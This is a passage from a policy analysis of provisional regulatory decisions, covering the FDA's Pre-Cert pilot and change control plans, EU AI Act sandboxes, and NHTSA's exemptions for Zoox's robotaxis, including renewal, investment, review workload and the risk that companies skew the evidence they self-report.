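The FDA had also tried approving the company more than the product. In 2017 it began a pilot called Pre-Cert (precertification) with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche. The agency planned to assess how well a company develops, tests and monitors its software. A company that did well could then bring some products to market with a shorter review or none, and would report on how they performed in use.

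The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that it could not implement the approach under existing law. Few products were suitable because the agency had tested the approach within the De Novo process, and it learned less than it had hoped. Its main lesson was that fast-changing software might benefit from a new kind of regulation, which Congress would have to authorize. Three months later, Congress authorized change control plans but not precertification.

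The difference between the two ideas matters because a good company can make a bad product, a point the FDA also relied on when it refused Harrison.ai's petition. A change control plan requires less trust because the FDA has already examined the product and the company may make only the kinds of changes the agency has agreed to.

Pre-Cert is also an example of a temporary arrangement that did end. It was easy to stop because few products depended on it and the FDA had described it as a test from the beginning.

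### Sandboxes under the EU's AI Act

While Zoox's permits and the FDA's plans each concern one company's product, the EU has tried to design a whole statute that can be revised as regulators learn. The AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time, supervised by a national authority.

The company and the authority first agree on a plan. The authority advises on what the Act requires and can stop the tests if it finds serious risks that nobody can reduce. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from fines under the Act, but must still compensate anyone it harms. At the end, the authority writes a report on what the company did and what both sides learned. The company can use the report as evidence that its system complies, but the report doesn't replace the usual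 assessment.

The companies need this advice because much of the Act is abstract. For example, software that ranks job applicants must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no percentage. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the details, but the European Commission had not yet adopted the sector-specific standards that companies need, according to *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026).

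Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that some of this uncertainty is useful. They describe a cycle with three levels. Lawmakers put pressure on companies by passing a general requirement. Each company works out what the requirement means for its own product, which produces evidence about what is feasible. One company's experience is not enough to change the law, so authorities, advisers and standards bodies have to collect evidence from many companies and pass it up to the Commission. If the Commission fixed every detail at the start, it would do so before companies had produced this evidence.

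Ten companies testing the recruitment software in sandboxes might discover that a single accuracy figure hides large differences between groups of applicants. A standards body could then require separate figures for each group. A rule that required 90% accuracy from the first day would have been clearer, but it would have missed those differences.

This is a good argument against fixing details too early, but it doesn't show that a law has to be vague for regulators to learn from experience. The Commission could have set a provisional figure and a date for reviewing it. Companies would then have known what to do in the meantime and had something definite to criticize. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues accept that uncertainty has drawbacks, and cite surveys in which it makes companies prepare unevenly and hesitate to invest. They defend it only "within reasonable bounds" and regard legal certainty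 as the long-term aim.

There is little evidence yet on whether the sandboxes work as intended. The Act as originally passed gave each member state until August 2, 2026 to have at least one running. But the EU has been revising the sandbox provisions through the Digital Omnibus, a disputed package of amendments. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues take this as a sign that the legal framework is uncertain too. A country that designs a sandbox now may have to redesign it before testing many products in it.

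The table compares how far the different arrangements meet the definition of a provisional decision.

| Arrangement | When someone looks again | Evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox's demonstration permit | Before exceeding 50 cars, and after a year | Reports, with no published pass mark | NHTSA |
| Zoox's commercial exemption | When Zoox seeks wider terms or a safety problem appears, and before production continues past July 2028 | Reports, judged partly by the public interest | NHTSA |
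| FDA change control plan | Before each planned update | Tests with a pass mark | The company |
| EU sandbox | At the end of the agreed period | Results of the agreed tests | A national authority |

### Do temporary permissions end?

Critics of provisional decisions can object that agencies tend to renew them, so a temporary permission becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Zoox's history gives this objection some support. Its one-year permit led straight to a two-year exemption for a much larger fleet. NHTSA's interim final rule of July 2026 also lets vehicles with a demonstration exemption be covered by a commercial one, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). If Zoox files a complete renewal application at least 60 days before the production period ends, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides.

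That last rule determines who is harmed when the agency is slow. If the exemption lapsed while NHTSA was still deciding, Zoox would have to stop production even with a perfect record. Because the exemption continues, NHTSA can avoid a difficult decision by delaying it. A compromise would be to let production continue during a late review but freeze it at the current rate, so that both the company and the agency have a reason to finish.

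A regulator should renew an exemption if the product turns out to be safe, but the review is useful only if it could have led to a different result. A different result becomes less likely as a fleet grows, because more passengers and workers rely on the service. NHTSA therefore had more freedom when Zoox had 64 cars than it will have if Zoox has 5,000. According to Baker Donelson, NHTSA plans to rewrite most of the requirements from which it exempted Zoox, which may make renewal unnecessary.

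### Investment under a permission that may end

Companies also object that they can't invest if an agency may change its mind. Suppose a robotaxi factory costs $50 million and earns $20 million a year, but only while the company has a permit to build cars. A two-year permit brings in $40 million, so the factory loses $10 million. If renewal would add two more years and another $40 million, the factory is worth building as long as the chance of renewal is above 25%. A company that has to guess at that chance may not build, but if the agency has published the safety record it expects, the company can estimate the chance from its own data.

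This is a stronger argument for stating the evidence in advance than against provisional decisions. It also shows why NHTSA lets cars stay in use after the two-year production period. Doing so weakens the limit but makes the investment possible, because a company would be reluctant to build a car in the last month of the exemption if it had to scrap the car a month later.

Businesses seem to prefer temporary permission to none. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce "strongly supports" Zoox's application for a temporary exemption (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*). For a company whose product the standards don't allow, the realistic alternative was to wait years for NHTSA to rewrite them.

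### The cost of looking again

An agency that promises to review its decisions needs staff to do it. NHTSA has struggled even with first decisions. When it announced its faster process, it conceded that critics had "rightly" complained about reviews taking years. The new process moves much of the work from before the exemption to after it. NHTSA can approve a vehicle sooner because it no longer has to settle every future condition, but it must then read the reports and decide each request for wider terms.

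Suppose each car has one reportable event a month and an official needs 15 minutes to assess it. For 64 cars, this takes 16 hours a month. For 5,000 cars, it takes 1,250 hours, which is full-time work for about eight people, and Zoox is only one company. If NHTSA doesn't have the staff, the reports will pile up unread, and it won't be able to use them to revise the provisional exemption.

An agency can reduce the burden by requiring fewer reports. In 2025, NHTSA narrowed its general order on crash reporting because it had seldom followed up on some types of crash. This saves time, but the agency has to guess which reports will matter. It could also sample minor events and study only serious ones in full.

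### Evidence from the company under review

The hardest objection to answer is that the company produces much of the evidence the agency will use to judge it. A company can leave an important fact out of its reports, as Cruise did, but it can also distort the evidence without hiding anything. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that companies adapt to whatever regulators measure, so compliance can improve while the harm moves elsewhere. Paz offers this as a general argument, not as a finding about particular companies.

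Zoox's demonstration permit shows how this could happen. The company had to report any car that was stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes. It could reduce the number of these reports by making its cars better at getting out of trouble, which is what NHTSA wants, or by telling its remote assistants to get every car moving within 110 seconds, even if waiting would be safer.

NHTSA made this kind of distortion easier to detect by asking for overlapping evidence. Zoox also had to list every unplanned input from a remote assistant, so a sudden increase in hurried interventions would appear in the monthly report. The company had to keep video of the events for at least four months, send NHTSA copies of its safety reports to state and local authorities, and let the agency inspect the cars. This evidence helps only if someone compares the records, as NHTSA did when it caught Cruise's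 omissions.

The FDA's change control plans are more exposed to the problem, because a company both designs the tests and judges the results. The FDA reviews the tests before the company knows how future versions of its device will perform, so the company can't switch to an easier test afterwards. The FDA could strengthen this safeguard by keeping a set of test cases that the company never sees.

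Outsiders can also check the evidence if they have access to it. In 2025, NHTSA withheld the appendices to Zoox's demonstration permit, including the list of routes, as confidential. For commercial exemptions, it plans to publish each operational authorization as it is issued, so a city or a competitor can at least see when the terms change.
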